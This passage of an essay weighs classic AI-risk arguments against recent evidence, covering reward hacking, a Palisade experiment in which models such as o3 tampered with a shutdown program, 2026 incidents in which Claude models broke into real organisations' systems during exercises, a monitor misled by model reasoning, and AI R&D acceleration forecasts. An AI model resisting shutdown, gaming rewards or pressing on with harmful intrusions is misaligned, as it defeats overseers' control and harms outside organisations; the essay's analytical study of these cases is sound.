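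They also expected machines to master language late. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he answered, "Well said." Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The error matters because a machine that understands people long before it can overpower them can help with safety research.

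Garfinkel had seen in 2020 that machines might learn human preferences. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises his reasoning: machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can specify exactly how to do either.

Barnett's side of the historical argument is stronger, but his scoring function could still fail if a powerful machine used it to choose plans. Suppose a language model scores most plans accurately, but about one plan in 10,000 is harmful and gets an excellent score. Someone who asks it about 20 plans will almost never see such an error. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100 of these harmful plans and may well choose one. So good answers to ordinary questions don't show that the function is safe to maximise.

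A year later Barnett restated his case more simply, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as people mean them. That is true of most everyday requests, and it counts heavily against the broom scenario. But developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and models can still earn the reward by meeting the letter of a task and missing its intent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that this problem, known as reward hacking, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

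### Tests and accidents

Researchers can now test Omohundro's prediction about shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. After the third, each model was warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The model could let this happen or tamper with the shutdown program. OpenAI's model o3 tampered with it in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown.

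Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down. It stopped tampering when they told it explicitly that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later reported that some newer models still tampered after being explicitly told not to, though small changes in wording made a large difference.

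The reasoning is similar to Omohundro's, since a machine that has stopped can't finish its problems. But his chess robot would resist however its owner worded the order. Clearer wording can remove the tendency in these models, so in them, at least, it is much weaker than the drive he described.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence in one respect, because they happened outside the laboratory. Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated this mostly as an operational mistake. By September the company had found a fourth incident and judged its models more harshly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic,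 2026) concluded that they had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

To test this, Anthropic restarted the most serious run from various points and edited what the model could see. Clearer evidence that the targets were real barely changed what the model did, even when it acknowledged possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

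These percentages have several weaknesses. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so the results may not carry over to real systems. The exercises also told the models to attack something. In addition, Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

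The company found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the incidents look more like Wiener's bottle factory or Russell's driverless car than like Yudkowsky's smile-maker, which behaves well only until it becomes powerful enough to stop doing so.

They do weaken the argument that people will catch problems at checkpoints. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this serious. In the worst case, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the behaviour, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

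### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best evidence so far on the intelligence explosion. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

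The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that this means AI alone has multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that this had surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

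If progress would run at a rate of 1 without AI's help and now runs at 1.7, AI contributes about 0.7 of the 1.7, or 41 per cent. Bostrom's crossover, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, would come at a rate of 2. Anthropic is close to that point but still below it on METR's central estimate, and far below it at the bottom of METR's range.

Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods draw on the same estimates from the same company. The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal in a year:

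- In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised this to 75.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his own date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
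- In November the group put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters openly admit when they were wrong. But a forecast that moves by years within months should have wide error bars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

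Outsiders also can't check most of the case. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This may be a sensible precaution in a race, but it also illustrates the strain that Armstrong and colleagues predicted, since rivalry kept the public from seeing evidence about a danger that affects everyone.

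The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky was right that AI could help improve itself in a way that Engelbart's mouse never did, and Hanson was right that this would take large organisations, a lot of hardware and many small advances. Whether the feedback becomes explosive is still unknown. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2019 that humans would more likely lose control gradually, is now among the most alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano warned in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

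### "Too early to worry"

Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars combined two predictions. One was that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. That could still prove right, though researchers now give much earlier dates in surveys. The other was that nobody could do anything productive about it in 2015. That soon proved wrong, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the method of training AI on human judgements had both appeared by 2017.

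McCarthy's version did worse. His reason for waiting was that understanding would come first, and people can check that prediction. Instead, companies built systems that can do a good deal of their own research work while their developers were still trying to find out why the systems behave as they do.

Recent critics are harder to assess. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, called the fear of extinction "complete and absolute nonsense" in Lehmann's interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). But he described a fear that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up, which Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on. Kaplan takes AI agents more seriously than chatbots, and he worries about cybersecurity, where the incidents of 2026 occurred.

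Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says this won't happen by 2030, which at least gives his prediction a date. He will probably be right, and many worried researchers would agree with him, but that would be little evidence about the risk in later decades. If he is wrong, no one will be alive to observe it. Worried people who say only that AI could cause extinction at some point are even harder to prove wrong, because their claim has no deadline.

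### A century of failed alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions of doom. After the First World War, people including a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Shortly after the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to keep getting worse. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

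All of them were intelligent and well informed, and Mueller is right that their mistaken confidence should embarrass anyone who feels sure of catastrophe now. Yudkowsky's warning about nanotechnology also proved wrong.

The comparison is weaker against people who give modest probabilities. Mueller is arguing against the claim that AI has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Suppose five earlier alarms had each described an independent danger with a real 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none of them would happen is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Five failures refute Wells, who said the end could not be evaded, but they are also the most likely outcome if every 10 per cent alarm was justified.

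Some predicted disasters may also have been avoided because people acted on the warnings. Governments that feared nuclear war set up hotlines and signed arms treaties, though it's hard to prove that these prevented one. And no list of this kind can include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.
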